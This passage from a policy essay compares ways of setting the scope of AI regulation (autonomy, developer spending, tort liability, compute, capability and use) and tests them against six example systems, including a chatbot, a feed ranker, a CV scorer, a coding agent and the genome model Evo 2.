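Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as they hand over more control to a system. A rule based on this idea could set legal tests using the questions in Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, such as which actions need human approval and whether people can undo them. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading already depend on how much a human intervenes, and SB 53 includes the absence of meaningful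 oversight in its definition of one kind of catastrophic incident.

Autonomy is a difficult basis for regulation because it is often a setting. A customer can switch off confirmations a minute after buying a product, so a regulator would have to monitor each installation. Human approval can also become a formality. An employee who approves 400 actions a day at five seconds each spends 33 minutes doing so and probably notices very little. A rule based on autonomy would also miss some risks, since a model with no tools could still explain to a novice how to make a weapon.

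### The developer as a company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating frontier AI companies instead of particular models. The rules could apply to companies whose total annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, for instance $1 billion. Those companies would have duties covering their security, internal governance and use of unreleased models. This approach fits the Medicare breach well, because the agent was for internal use and the failures included slow reporting by the company. A company also couldn't avoid these duties by splitting its work among several smaller models.

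Some rules already use size in this way. The Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million users. Adams and colleagues compare it to compute thresholds because legislators intended both to capture particular large companies. SB 53 uses revenue for its upper tier, but revenue can be a poor sign of capability. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A spending test could cover such a company, which a revenue test would miss.

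Critics can reply that a company's size doesn't make its models dangerous. Maldonado wants the strictest rules to depend on capability, and a test based on the company would miss a small team that distils a powerful model or removes the safeguards from an open one. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, still treats the choice of companies as one of the main decisions in implementing SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for duties that only a company can perform, such as protecting weights or supervising internal use, and weaker when the aim is to find every dangerous model.

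### Liability for outcomes

Liability does not depend on any of these categories. If courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, each company has a reason to take care, whether it uses a language model or logistic regression. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues for relying on liability even for extreme risks. Weil proposes strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, and punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes.

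The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers only injury, property damage and lost data, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on discrimination law.

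Liability cannot reverse deaths, and it works poorly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer is worth $20 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million, so its financial incentive to prevent the disaster is 2% of what it should be. Insurance would help only up to the policy limit. The punitive damages Weil proposes are meant to fill this gap, but they depend on a smaller accident happening first.

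Companies also have less incentive to prevent harm that is hard to trace. If one victim in 50 can prove what caused their injury, the company expects to pay for only 2% of the damage. Few people could show that a feed changed their vote, or that a hidden score lost them a job. If someone uses an anonymous tool to make a fake video, the victim may not know whom to sue.

### Six systems under six rules

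The table compares six systems: a chatbot without tools from a leading developer, an image generator from a small company, a feed ranker run by a large platform, a logistic regression that scores CVs from a small vendor, a coding agent that a startup built on a leading developer's model, and the genome model Evo 2.

The six rules cover, in order, systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code; uses on the EU's high-risk list; models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; models that, in tests, give expert-level help with weapons or cyberattacks; systems that act without approval for each step; and companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

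| System | Generative | Use | Compute | Capability | Autonomy | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes | Depends | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |
| Image generator | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Feed ranker | No | No | Probably not | Untested | Arguable | Yes |
| CV scorer | No | Yes | No | No | Depends | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | No | Probably | Probably | Yes | Depends |
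| Genome model | Arguable | No | No | Arguable | No | No |

The chatbot becomes high-risk if an employer uses it to rank applicants, or perhaps if its provider doesn't clearly exclude such uses. Its compute is probably above the threshold, but outsiders often have to estimate the figure. Its measured capability depends on which tests the regulator accepts and whether evaluators run them with the model's safeguards on or off.

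The compute entry for the feed ranker is a guess based on the size of typical ranking models, since platforms seldom publish the figure. Testing the ranker for weapons capabilities would be pointless, and no standard test measures how far a ranking formula can shift opinion. Whether the ranker is autonomous depends on what counts as an action. It reorders millions of feeds without anyone's approval, but it can't send a payment or delete a file. The CV scorer is a simpler case, because it acts alone if low scores trigger automatic rejections but not if a recruiter reads each file.

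When a startup builds a coding agent on another developer's model, the agent inherits its compute and capability from that model, so rules based on compute or capability would normally apply to the model's developer. A rule based on the company would also cover that developer but not the startup, which decides what commands the agent may run.

Evo 2 is generative in the statistical sense, but most laws don't list DNA among the outputs they cover. Its training compute is roughly a 45th of SB 53's threshold. The 2023 Biden order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Evo 2 would have exceeded it. A capability test based on conversation would reveal nothing dangerous in the model, but a test in which experts used it to design sequences might.

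Every rule in the table misses something important. Only the generative rule covers the small image generator, although a list of banned uses could include "nudification". Only the use rule clearly covers the CV scorer, and only the company rule clearly covers the feed ranker. No rule clearly covers the genome model.

### Combining lines

A legislature could give each harm its own trigger. It could require labels on generated content, bias tests for hiring and lending, approval and logging for agents, and catastrophic-risk evaluations for models that exceed a compute threshold, with a lower threshold for biology. It could also place security duties on the largest developers and leave existing liability rules in force. Korea's law already combines three triggers. Maldonado also favours keeping the layers of regulation separate, because laws on frontier models don't protect privacy or civil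 rights and would lose their focus if they were extended to do so.

In the earlier example of a market with 100 systems, a rule on generated content covered 12 of the 20 harmful systems and 28 harmless ones. Suppose a second rule, on high-risk uses, covers 6 of the remaining 8 harmful systems and 10 more harmless ones. Together the two rules leave 2 harmful systems uncovered instead of 8, but they cover 56 systems in total instead of 40. The extra coverage is less of a burden if each duty is specific to its harm, since the maker of a harmless cartoon generator would only have to add a label.

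A rule covers more systems with each added trigger if any one is enough, and fewer if all must be met. Korea's triggers are alternatives. SB 53 imposes duties only when conditions on breadth and compute are both met, and its heaviest duties also have a revenue condition. A legislator who adds a required condition to make a rule more accurate may also create another way to avoid it.

The main drawback is that the rules overlap. A large developer might sell a hiring agent, built on its own frontier model, in the EU and several American states. It would have to mark the agent's letters, test the agent's rankings for bias from December 2027, and have a risk framework for the model. If the model caused a critical safety incident, the developer would have 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California, and the two periods start from different events. A leading developer can pay people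 to keep track of this. A startup with ten employees has more trouble, even if very few of the requirements apply to it, because it has to check every trigger to find that out.

When states copy each other's laws, developers have less trouble complying with them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. CSIS compared nine frontier frameworks from governments and industry and found that all nine included a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The frameworks differed over which companies, models and harms to cover, so legislators seem to agree more easily on what a developer should do than on where to draw the line.

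A federal law could simplify the system or create new disputes about its boundaries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from 2026 that uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and would require audits by licensed verifiers every six months. For three years, the act would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or sell AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the most likely to be blocked, while a law on hiring decisions would mostly survive. If a state law made a company retrain its chatbot before selling it, a court would have to decide whether that law regulated development or use.
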